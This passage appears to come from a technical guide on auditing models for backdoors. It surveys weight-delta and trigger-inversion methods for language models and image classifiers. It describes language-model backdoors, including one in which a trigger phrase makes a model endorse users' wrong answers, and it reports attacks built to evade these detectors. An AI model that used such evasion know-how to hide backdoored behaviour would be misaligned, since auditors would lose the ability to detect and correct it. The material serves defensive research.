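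The thresholds did not transfer between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, even though the statistic separated the two groups perfectly within each rank. An auditor can easily correct for this by reading the rank from the adapter's settings file and calibrating the threshold for that rank.

The same statistic did worse on a different model family. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, its AUC was 0.56, while the average norm's was 1.00. But Lelle had only six adapters for that test. With so few, a useless statistic has at least a 10% chance of separating the groups perfectly, so the result is weak evidence for switching to the average norm.

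Sun and colleagues' classifier was highly accurate on adapters for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, so a large base model does not by itself make adapters impossible to screen. The classifier read the whole weight delta and was trained on many labelled adapters, while Lelle's statistic used almost only the size of each update. The two studies also used different tasks and training settings, so they do not show how much each difference contributed to the results. For a large base model, a trained classifier is the better choice if the auditor can produce the labelled adapters.

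Security companies are starting to offer similar checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. A buyer should ask which labelled adapters CrowdStrike used for calibration and whether the threshold holds for the buyer's base model and LoRA rank.

### Checking only the output layer

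For an image classifier, a screen can concentrate on the output layer, which turns the features that the earlier layers extract from a picture into class scores. In the usual design, the score for a class is

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of extracted features, w is the class's row of weights and b is a constant called the bias. A trigger changes h, and the output layer has to turn this change into a high score for the attacker's class. Many different triggers could therefore leave similar traces in this layer.

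Reese and colleagues describe a simple test for a trigger that works on every class. In many networks, the values in h are never negative, so training can raise the score of the attacker's class by giving it unusually large positive weights. The test adds up each class's row of weights and looks for an outlier. Suppose nine of the sign classifier's ten classes have sums ranging from 1.8 to 2.4, and "speed limit" has a sum of 5.1. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives (5.1 − 2.4) ÷ (5.1 − 1.8) = 0.82. For ten values, anything above about 0.47 is unusual at the 5% level. Some clean architectures also have uneven rows, so labelled clean and backdoored models help set a better threshold.

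Two detectors published in May 2026 extend this idea. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that some backdoors barely change the average weight but raise the bias or alter the row's extreme values. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several indicators and compares the result with a pattern established in advance for clean models. It needs no images. In tests with more than 5,000 backdoored models, it caught 97.17% of them, had a false-positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model.

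The second detector, HTell, feeds random lists of features straight into a network's final layers and records the class scores, rather than inspecting the weights. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that a backdoor enlarges the range of features that the network assigns to the attacker's class. The scores should therefore be fairly even across classes in a clean classifier, but tend to favour the attacker's class in a backdoored one. The method needs neither real images nor a classifier trained on labelled models. It caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of just over 700 clean ones (about 15), taking roughly 13 milliseconds per model.

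Both papers cover only image classifiers, and each false-positive rate is an overall figure for a mix of architectures and four datasets. The rate for a particular architecture could be much higher. An auditor should run either detector on several clean models with the same architecture and number of classes as the suspect model before relying on its threshold.

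## Comparing a fine-tuned checkpoint with its base model

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect checkpoint and study only what fine-tuning changed. This requires far fewer models than training a classifier on labelled adapters, and one method can identify a word of the trigger without running the suspect checkpoint. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

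### Finding the true base

The sender's description is not enough to identify the base model. Hugging Face has an optional field for it, but nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement showing that more than 60% of the models on the site document no parent. The paper's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model and compares the sample with 37 known bases. In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, it identified the right parent every time and produced no false matches among 107 wrong pairings.

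Closely related base models are harder to tell apart. A fine-tuned model can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B almost equally well, in which case the tool reports a tie. Subtracting the wrong version would add the developer's changes between releases to the delta.

If the auditor has only one candidate base, a simpler test is to check whether the two models share any ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a score for this, computed from the weights alone. On small benchmark models, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independent models and from models trained only to imitate another model's outputs.

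Some models are averages of several fine-tuned models, so they have no single base. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate the proportions if the auditor names the likely parents. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values. The auditor can then combine the parents' weights in the estimated proportions and subtract the result from the merged model's weights.

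### Aligning the two files

The auditor has to pair each weight with its counterpart in the other file. The two files may use different names for the same tensor, so the auditor matches tensors by role and layer, such as "attention query matrix, layer 5", and checks that the shapes agree. The rows may also be in a different order. For example, converting a Llama-family model to GGUF rearranges the rows of two attention matrices in each layer, and the auditor has to reverse this.

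Bin Adil and Aamir use cosine similarity to show how much alignment matters. This measure is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. After the rows were put back in order, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. At 4 bits, rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so the auditor should ask for the unquantised version.

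Rounding also affects 16-bit weights. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.5 in this format gives 0.5, because the next available number is about 0.504. Rounding removes every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains. If the base is 32-bit and the suspect is in bfloat16, rounding alone will make most weights look changed. The auditor should round the base to the suspect's format before comparing the two.

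### Computing the weight delta

With the files aligned, the calculation is short:

1. Convert both sets of weights to 32-bit numbers and subtract the base from the suspect, one tensor at a time.
2. Divide the Frobenius norm of each tensor's delta by the norm of the base tensor, to get the relative size of the change.
3. Count the share of weights that changed.
4. Check whether a few rows or columns hold most of the change.
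5. Compare the list of changed layers with the sender's account of the training.

The table shows invented results for a language model with 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Part of the model | Relative change | Weights changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0 | 0% | The sender froze them |
| Attention matrices, all layers | 0.08% | 93% | Typical of full fine-tuning |
| Feed-forward matrices, layers 0 to 30 | 0.09% | 94% | Typical of full fine-tuning |
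| Feed-forward output matrix, layer 31 | 0.60% | 94% | Eight columns hold nearly all the extra change, so inspect those eight neurons |

The last row resembles the direct edits to a few neurons described earlier. A mismatch between the changes and the sender's account also needs an explanation. For example, the attention matrices may have changed even though the sender reported training only the feed-forward layers.

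A very large change in every layer suggests the wrong base model, a misalignment or reordered neurons. Reordering does not affect the singular values, so if they match the base's but the individual weights do not, the auditor should ask the sender why.

### Why a large delta is not evidence of a backdoor

The size of the delta depends mainly on how the sender trained the model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models with their bases, counting a bfloat16 weight as unchanged if its stored value was identical. In one model built on an 8-billion-weight Qwen base, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning from the same base left 79.9% unchanged. Across all the models compared, the share of unchanged weights ranged from 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning and from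 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning.

The location of the changes is also weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues examined one layer in five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same base model but used different data. In a typical pair of runs, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Clean training therefore tends to change the same weights across runs. Rounding contributes because it is more likely to erase a small update to a large weight.

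A small delta doesn't rule out a backdoor either. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the early layers by only 0.06% to 0.11% of the base's norm, and backdoors fitted into changes of about that size. The auditor has to check how the delta changes the model's response to particular inputs, as well as how large it is.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned model has become unusually sensitive. A network has to detect a trigger to respond to it, so training should change how the early layers process the trigger's tokens.

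The test models answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, and the models learned to correct it. In the backdoored models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the question made the model agree with the user instead. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers.

Khilar first runs the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral sentence openings. At each layer l, it averages the inputs to the matrices to get a vector x, the base model's internal representation of token k at that layer. This is better than the token's starting representation because each layer changes the numbers before passing them on. The calculation takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the results can be reused for every later suspect with the same base,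 without ever running the suspect.

Next, Khilar multiplies each representation by the weight delta and measures the length of the result:

σₗ(k) = (1/m) × Σ ‖ΔW xₗ(k)‖

The sum covers the m matrices that take the token as input in one part of the layer, either attention or the feed-forward block. ΔW is the suspect model's matrix minus the same matrix in the reference model, here a clean fine-tune of the same base. The vertical bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

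Suppose a delta has two rows, (0.3, 0.01) and (0.4, 0). Multiplying it by a token's vector (1, 0) gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Multiplying it by a second token's vector (0, 1) gives (0.01, 0), which has length 0.01. Fine-tuning has changed the layer's output for the first token 50 times as much as its output for the second.

### Why the scores need standardising

These raw scores are almost useless by themselves. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores. Fine-tuning tends to change a model's response to the same tokens whatever the training data, because the pattern comes from the base. A token with a high raw score may therefore score high in every fine-tune of that base.

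Khilar therefore asks whether a token's score is high compared with its usual score in clean models:

zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μₗ(k)) ÷ sₗ(k)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score over all pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs, and a sixth serves as the reference. Setting a minimum value for s prevents a token from getting an enormous z just because its score hardly varies.

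Suppose "capital" has a raw score of 0.90, a clean mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while "ledger" has a raw score of 0.60, a clean mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04. "Capital" has the higher raw score, but "ledger" has the higher z, at 10 compared with 1.

In Khilar's test of three triggers, the standardised scores identified all three and the raw scores identified none. In another early test, the method worked with clean models trained on an unrelated task, so the auditor does not need to know or copy the sender's training data.

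The final step takes each token's highest z over several early layers, skipping parts that did not change. It then reports the top token made up of at least three letters. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. For this backdoor, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

### Results and false alarms

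The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. The two designs normalise and store their numbers differently, so the result does not depend on one architecture. However, Khilar used only six trigger phrases across the 14 models, training several models for each phrase. The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen, but Khilar left them out of the total because the clean Qwen models had learned the task poorly.

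The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the threshold at the highest z among clean models not used for calibration. This flagged every backdoored model, but also two clean ones that Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

A suspect model trained at a low learning rate stays close to the base, so subtracting the reference model's changes from the suspect's leaves mostly the reference's changes, which can look unusual even when the suspect is clean. Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's changes to the typical clean size before subtracting. False alarms fell from two of six clean models to none, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. Zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 39%, so an auditor should test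 the threshold on more clean models. If these come from different senders, their learning rates will probably differ, and the rescaling will be essential.

### Limits of Khilar's test

All the evidence comes from one synthetic task with one payload, and the largest model had about 0.5 billion weights. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a far higher share than in the pretraining attacks described earlier. A trigger made of digits or punctuation would not appear in the output because the method discards such tokens.

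Khilar also froze the embeddings, the table of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. This made the test harder in one respect, because earlier methods found triggers by looking for unusual changes in that table. But many senders also train the embeddings, which may leave part of the trace in the table, and this method does not examine it.

Khilar also built backdoors designed to evade the detection method, and two approaches reduced recovery to zero while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. With one of them, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but other tokens ranked above it when the rankings were combined. Reporting the top candidate from every part would have caught these triggers, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe if its sender knows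 the method, and some backdoors provably cannot be found from weights at all.

### Using the main directions of the delta

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, analyse the two matrices in each layer that write the results of attention and the feed-forward block back into the model's running representation of the text. They subtract the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned ones, then use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each difference changes that representation most. They take 20 directions from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.

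The method uses these directions to monitor a running model. It first runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. This should catch a trigger that pushes the activations strongly along a direction that fine-tuning added.

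The false-positive rate falls as the number of ordinary conversations grows. Among n similar harmless inputs, the newest has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value on any one direction and a 1/n chance of giving the highest, so the chance of a false alarm across t directions is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, which gives a 32-layer model 1,160 directions. With 45,000 conversations, the rate is then at most about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%.

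Fully fine-tuned models and models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning had average detection rates of 93% to 100%, counting alarms raised by the time the model finished its answer. Four of the five LoRA backdoors were detected at a rate of 100%, but the fifth reached 67%, and 27% before the model began to answer. Its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range probably covered them. With different trigger words, the rate was 70% by the end of the answer and 53% before it began.

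The two methods are useful at different stages of an audit:

| | Khilar | Zhong and Raghunathan |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the layer | Matrices that read the token | Matrices that write the result |
| Needed besides the suspect and base | About six clean fine-tunes | Many ordinary conversations |
| Runs the suspect | No | Yes |
| Result | A likely trigger token | An alarm on an unusual input |
| Can work before anyone uses the trigger | Yes | No |

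Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore ordinary models from well-known developers, and found some connected with mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The strongest directions in a delta can therefore reflect harmless training. The base matters here too, because when they applied the method to the suspect's weights without subtracting the base's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

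*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the directions into words, so the auditor does not have to wait for a triggered input. The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They estimated how the base model's later layers would transform each direction and listed the words that direction would make more or less likely. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, "whale" ranked first. In 11 of 12 settings, a word connected with the payload ranked in the top ten of about 72,600.

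These results are promising, but the conditions were favourable. The backdoor probably accounted for much of the delta, because between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained it. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the top words might describe only the legitimate part. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list of unrelated words.

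Petrowitsch and colleagues also built variants to evade detection. Those that targeted the weight comparison pushed "whale" from first place to 101st and 261st, but it stayed first in a comparison of the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. A variant that targeted the output comparison pushed "whale" down to 8,582nd there, but it stayed first in the weight comparison. An auditor who can run both models safely should therefore use both comparisons.

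### A trace is not the mechanism

A token can score highly even if the backdoor doesn't depend on the scanned weights. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. The scores therefore correlate with the backdoor, but the changes that training left in those weights were not necessary for the model to carry out the behaviour.

One reason is that the backdoor was spread redundantly over the early layers. Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not remove it. In three models, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively before the backdoor stopped working. Conversely, one Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training, yet its trigger still ranked first.

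*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a paper on how language models store facts, warns that successfully editing a model at a suspected location does not show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that resetting the highest-scoring layers will clean a model.

A trace may not come from a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a clean control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. They searched for triggers with a method similar to Khilar's, but without clean fine-tunes for standardising. The trigger word "BadMagic" ranked first in both the backdoored models and their controls. For a backdoor triggered by questions about Elon Musk, the best trigger word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had found what the models learned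 to recognise, whether or not it changed their behaviour.

Khilar's decoys only partly address this problem. The word "ledger" appears in the trigger and two of the five decoys, while "tally" appears in one decoy. A method that only detected words common in the added phrases would also rank "ledger" higher. In an early test with raw scores and a different trigger, "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models but 107th in a matched model trained to answer honestly, which suggests that more than frequency is involved. The test had only one control, so it does not establish how often a harmless phrase would score highly.

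The auditor therefore has to test each candidate separately, adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. If "Quartz ledger:" makes the suspect model endorse wrong capital cities but doesn't affect the base model, the auditor has evidence of harmful behaviour as well as a trace. If nothing changes, the candidate may be harmless or only part of the trigger.

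## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that causes a suspect image classifier to misclassify inputs. The auditor usually needs the model's weights and some clean images, but no base model. A successful search produces a picture of a possible trigger and the class it triggers, which are much easier to check than a suspicion score.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

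Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the approach in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Getting a classifier to label a photograph of a stop sign "yield" normally means altering much of the picture. In the backdoored sign classifier, however, adding a small yellow square to a photograph of any other sign is enough to get it labelled "speed limit". For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore estimates the smallest change that makes the classifier assign photographs to that class, then looks for a class that needs a much smaller change than the others.

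For a candidate class t, the method alters every pixel of a clean image x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Here Δ is the pattern, which gives a colour for each pixel, and m is the mask, which sets how much of that colour to use. A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. If m is 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 80 and a pattern value of 200 ends up at 140. The same mask and pattern apply to every image.

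The search looks for the mask and pattern that give the lowest value of

loss(f(x′), t) + λ × |m|

over the clean images. The loss is small when the classifier f assigns the altered image to class t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so the second term penalises large triggers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the software calculates how a slight change in each value of the mask and pattern would affect the total, then moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. It also adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t. It then repeats the search for the next class.

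### Testing for an unusually small mask

Suppose the ten searches on the sign classifier end with mask sizes of 95, 100, 104, 98, 110, 102, 97, 105, 99 and 20, the last of which is for "speed limit". Neural Cleanse looks for outliers using the median absolute deviation:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Find how far each size is from 99.5, and take the median of these distances, which is 3.5.
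3. Multiply by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. This gives 5.19.
4. Divide each distance by 5.19 to get the class's anomaly index, and flag any class that has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

"Speed limit" has an index of 79.5 ÷ 5.19 = 15.3, so the method flags it. The class with a mask of 110 has an index of 10.5 ÷ 5.19 = 2.02, which is also above 2, but the method ignores it because an unusually large mask does not suggest a backdoor.

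Using the standard deviation would make the outlier look less extreme, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. For these ten sizes the standard deviation is 26, and "speed limit" is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

### How closely the result matches the real trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The highest index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in their clean counterparts. In four of the networks, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image, and the search found a similar shape in the same place. For the traffic-sign network, the reconstructed mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real 4 × 4 square.

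The other two were face-recognition networks from another team, with triggers that covered 7% of the image. The reconstructed triggers were in different places from the real ones and about 6 and 11 times smaller, but they still worked on more than 97.5% of images. A network can learn a looser rule than the attacker intended, so a reconstructed trigger may identify the attacker's target class without looking like the attacker's trigger.

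### Triggers that a small mask cannot describe

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small, fixed pattern works on images from every class. Several kinds of trigger break this assumption.

A blended trigger mixes a faint picture into the whole image. On a 32 × 32 pixel image, a blend that uses 10% of the pattern's colour everywhere has a mask size of 0.1 × 1,024 = 102. The change is hard to see, but the mask is about as large as the clean classes' masks in the example, so its size doesn't stand out. A large solid trigger causes the same problem. On the traffic-sign network, the backdoored class's mask no longer stood out when the trigger was a white square wider than 14 of the image's 32 pixels.

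A warping trigger bends the image slightly, so each new pixel depends on nearby pixels in the original. No fixed pattern can reproduce this on different photographs. With an input-specific trigger, a second network generates a different pattern for each image, and the pattern for one image does not work on another.

Some triggers work on only one class, such as a sticker that affects stop signs but not other signs. A search that requires success on every class may miss them. Searching each pair of classes separately can find them, and this worked in a small test on digits, but a ten-class model then needs 90 searches instead of 10, and a 43-class model needs 1,806.

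An attacker can also plant several backdoors. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, the outlier test became unreliable because small masks were no longer unusual. The backdoored classes still had smaller masks than the clean ones, so the auditor should check the mask sizes as well as the flags. If several triggers lead to the same class, one search will probably find only one of them.

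### Searching inside the network

Other methods look for the trigger's effect on a network's internal values, which may be simpler than its effect on the pixels. ABS, from the same year as Neural Cleanse, stimulates individual neurons to identify any that push many different images towards one class. It then searches for an input that activates those neurons. Reese and colleagues consider this kind of search more precise than one that works only on pixels, but slow for networks with many neurons.

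Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They noticed that triggered images tend to produce similar values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the images show. FeatureRE therefore applies a mask and pattern to these internal values instead of the pixels, usually at the last convolutional layer. Suppose a photograph produces the values (2, 7, 1, 4) there. If the mask selects the last two and the pattern sets them to 6 and 9, the rest of the network receives (2, 7, 6, 9).

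Real images might not produce those values, so FeatureRE also trains a small network to alter the images, and takes the pattern from the internal values of the altered images. The search requires the altered images to resemble the originals, the selected values to vary little from image to image, and the mask to be small. Because the alteration can differ between images, the method can represent a warp or a colour filter. It flags the model if the reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time. In tests with seven kinds of attack on four image datasets, it classified 93% of models correctly on average.

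FeatureRE still depends on a clear difference between the trigger's internal values and those of ordinary images. Xu, Liu and colleagues found in *BAN* (2024) that searches of this kind rely too much on such differences and take a lot of computation. They propose adding information about neuron activations.

UNICORN makes fewer assumptions about which representation of an image makes the trigger simplest. It learns a transformation from pixels to another representation, such as the strengths of coarse and fine detail, while it searches for a mask and trigger pattern in that representation. The UNICORN paper reports that the reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across nine architectures and eight kinds of attack. The search therefore finds effective triggers in backdoored models, but a search can also find them in clean models, so this figure is not a detection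 rate.

### Comparing internal representations without images

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses no images. It splits the network near the middle and treats the values there as the network's internal representation of an image. For each class, it searches for two artificial representations that the second half of the network assigns to that class. The first only has to score highly for the class, while the second must also suppress the other classes' scores, which should bring out any effect of a backdoor.

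BARBIE then mixes the first kind of representation for class k into the second kind for class b, and records the smallest share of k that changes the network's prediction to k. If the prediction changes from "stop" to "yield" once "yield" makes up 30% of the mixture, the score for that pair is 0.30.

Both high and low scores can be suspicious. In a preliminary test with real images, a clean network's average scores were around 0.5. A backdoor that worked on every class raised the average for the attacker's class to 0.65, because the trigger was hard to override. An input-specific backdoor lowered it to 0.17. The detector compares the scores, their averages and their spread with the ranges found in known clean models.

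The table shows the share of backdoored models that three methods detected in Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They trained 200 backdoored models for each attack.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on every class | 8.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 18.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Colour filter | 15.8% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
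| Patch, works on one class | 16.7% | 8.4% | 92.8% |
| Different pattern for each image | 0% | 6.5% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 4–7% | about 4% | 3.7% |

Neural Cleanse did badly even on patches, the kind of trigger it was meant for, although it had caught all six models in its own paper. The published threshold did not work on these models, so Zhang and colleagues chose a new one using known clean and backdoored examples. The large gap between their results and the original paper's suggests the search is sensitive to its settings. ABS did much better on triggers that work on every class, but its results also depended on the dataset. On handwritten digits, it caught only 19.7% of the patch backdoors.

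BARBIE performed well across more than 10,000 models and 14 kinds of attack, but it needs clean models of the same kind to set its ranges. The researchers used about 60 for each dataset and chose different settings for each one. An auditor with an unfamiliar model may have no known backdoors to test those settings on. When 5% or 10% of the supposedly clean models had backdoors, BARBIE still caught more than 90% of backdoored models in most tests.

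### TrojAI's results on images

TrojAI tested trigger inversion on hidden models, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. The table gives the AUC of each team's inversion-based detector in the image rounds. A dash means the final report lists no such result.

| Round | Purdue-led team | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
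| Classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

The best detectors were consistent from round to round, but teams using the same general approach on the same models got very different results. Indiana's detector in August 2020 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than always predicting a 50% probability, so it must have been extremely confident about some wrong answers.

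K-Arm, a method from a Purdue-led team, saves time by not finishing the trigger search for every class. It works on one class for a few steps and then chooses which class to continue with, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a class whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still be picked again. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, and slightly improved accuracy. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's target class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a scanner that kept only the smallest masks after the first round would have missed it.

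SRI's TopoTrigger favours triggers that form a few connected shapes rather than scattered pixels. It produces several different candidates, and a trained classifier evaluates them by their shape, colour and effect on the model. Accuracy improved by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of labelled models, so this version needs a collection of comparable models.

### Object detectors

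An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and assigns each box a class. A trigger might affect any of the boxes, work only near one kind of object, or make the detector miss an object. These possibilities make the search much larger. In TrojAI's first object-detection round, scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours per model on average, 300 times the ten-minute limit.

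ODSCAN, from a Purdue-led team, narrows the search in stages. It first picks the pairs of classes an attack is most likely to connect, such as "cat" turning into "dog". It places a candidate trigger near objects of the first class and optimises it briefly for all the boxes, then continues with only those that respond most strongly. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, because a physical attack would probably use something like a sticker. A scan takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, about half of them backdoored, ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

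Some attacks affect the whole scene. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested ODSCAN on three such attacks, which made objects change class, disappear or appear. ODSCAN flagged none of the backdoored models. These attacks do not link a particular pair of classes, and some of the triggers were patterned, whereas ODSCAN looks for a single-colour patch.

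Their own method, DistScan, looks for a backdoor without reconstructing a trigger. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes before a final step removes the duplicates. DistScan counts the classes of these early proposals on clean images and compares their proportions with those in the training data. If 20% of the labelled objects in the training data were bicycles, a clean detector should propose bicycles at about that rate. A backdoor that turns objects into bicycles may raise the rate even when no trigger is present.

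DistScan classified 97.0% of models correctly on average, but the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same models, so this figure is optimistic. In a broader test with 360 more models, its average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan requires the class proportions of the training data, which an auditor may have to get from the sender. If the sender gives false proportions, the comparison is unreliable.

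### Signs that a search has gone wrong

If the auditor has too few clean images, the search may find a pattern that works only on those images. Testing the reconstructed trigger on images kept out of the search will reveal this. A pattern that works on all 20 search images but only 8 of 20 fresh ones is probably not a general trigger. Even a pattern that works on all 20 fresh images could have a true success rate of about 86%.

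Scans take longer and raise more false alarms when a model has many classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 5.2 hours to scan a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, and estimated up to 17 days for more complex networks. Stopping most searches early cut the 5.2-hour scan to 1.3 hours. Yu and colleagues report that BARBIE, a newer method, took more than five hours on a 200-class model. On the 1,283-class network, Neural Cleanse flagged the attacker's class and 23 others. The attacker's class had the smallest mask, so an auditor with a long list of flagged classes should start with the one that has the smallest mask.

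The anomaly index is also unreliable when a model has very few classes. With only two, both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so each class gets an index of 0.67 however small its mask is. The auditor then has to compare the masks with those from clean models of the same kind.

Unstable optimisation is harder to notice because the software still returns a result. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse can fail when the trigger's size, shape or pattern changes, and that it needs careful tuning for each model and dataset. Neural Cleanse can also settle on a poor solution and miss the patch triggers it was designed to find, according to *Pick your Poison* (2023). The auditor should repeat each search from several starting points and keep the smallest mask that works. If the ranking of the classes changes a lot between runs,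 the outlier test is unreliable.

A search can also find a convincing trigger in a clean model. *Pick your Poison* shows a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the network was responding to a normal feature of the class. Other cases are less obvious and may be natural trojans, which are weaknesses the model learned without an attacker. Reese and colleagues note that in object detectors, patches optimised against clean models can work more than 50% of the time, while reconstructed versions of real triggers sometimes work only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a reconstructed backdoor trigger from a patch that works on a clean model.

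A TrojAI tool called Ex-Ray compares the internal features that a trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely match, it treats the trigger as natural. Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and ABS's by 17% to 41%.

A search that finds no trigger is weak evidence that the model is clean. TrojAI researchers showed that an attacker can train a model so that these searches miss its trigger. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on a backdoor designed to be undetectable. The three methods had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A search can also miss a backdoor that stays dormant until someone converts or fine-tunes the model.

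## Finding triggers in language models

Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. A method for images, such as Neural Cleanse, can make a pixel slightly yellower and measure whether the classifier's score for "speed limit" rises slightly. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between "ledger" and "tally". There are also far too many phrases to try one by one.

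The unknown payload is an even bigger obstacle. A sign classifier with ten classes has only ten possible target classes, so a search can try each one. A language model's payload could be a fixed sentence, a flaw in the code it writes or a political slant. An auditor who doesn't know the payload doesn't know which output the search should try to produce.

The trigger may also be a combination of words, a meaning or a style rather than a single phrase. Krčo and colleagues cite an attack that spreads the pieces of a trigger across a whole conversation.

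An auditor may want to determine whether a model has a backdoor, find its trigger, or notice when someone activates the backdoor while the model is in use. A method that does well at one of these tasks can fail at the others.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

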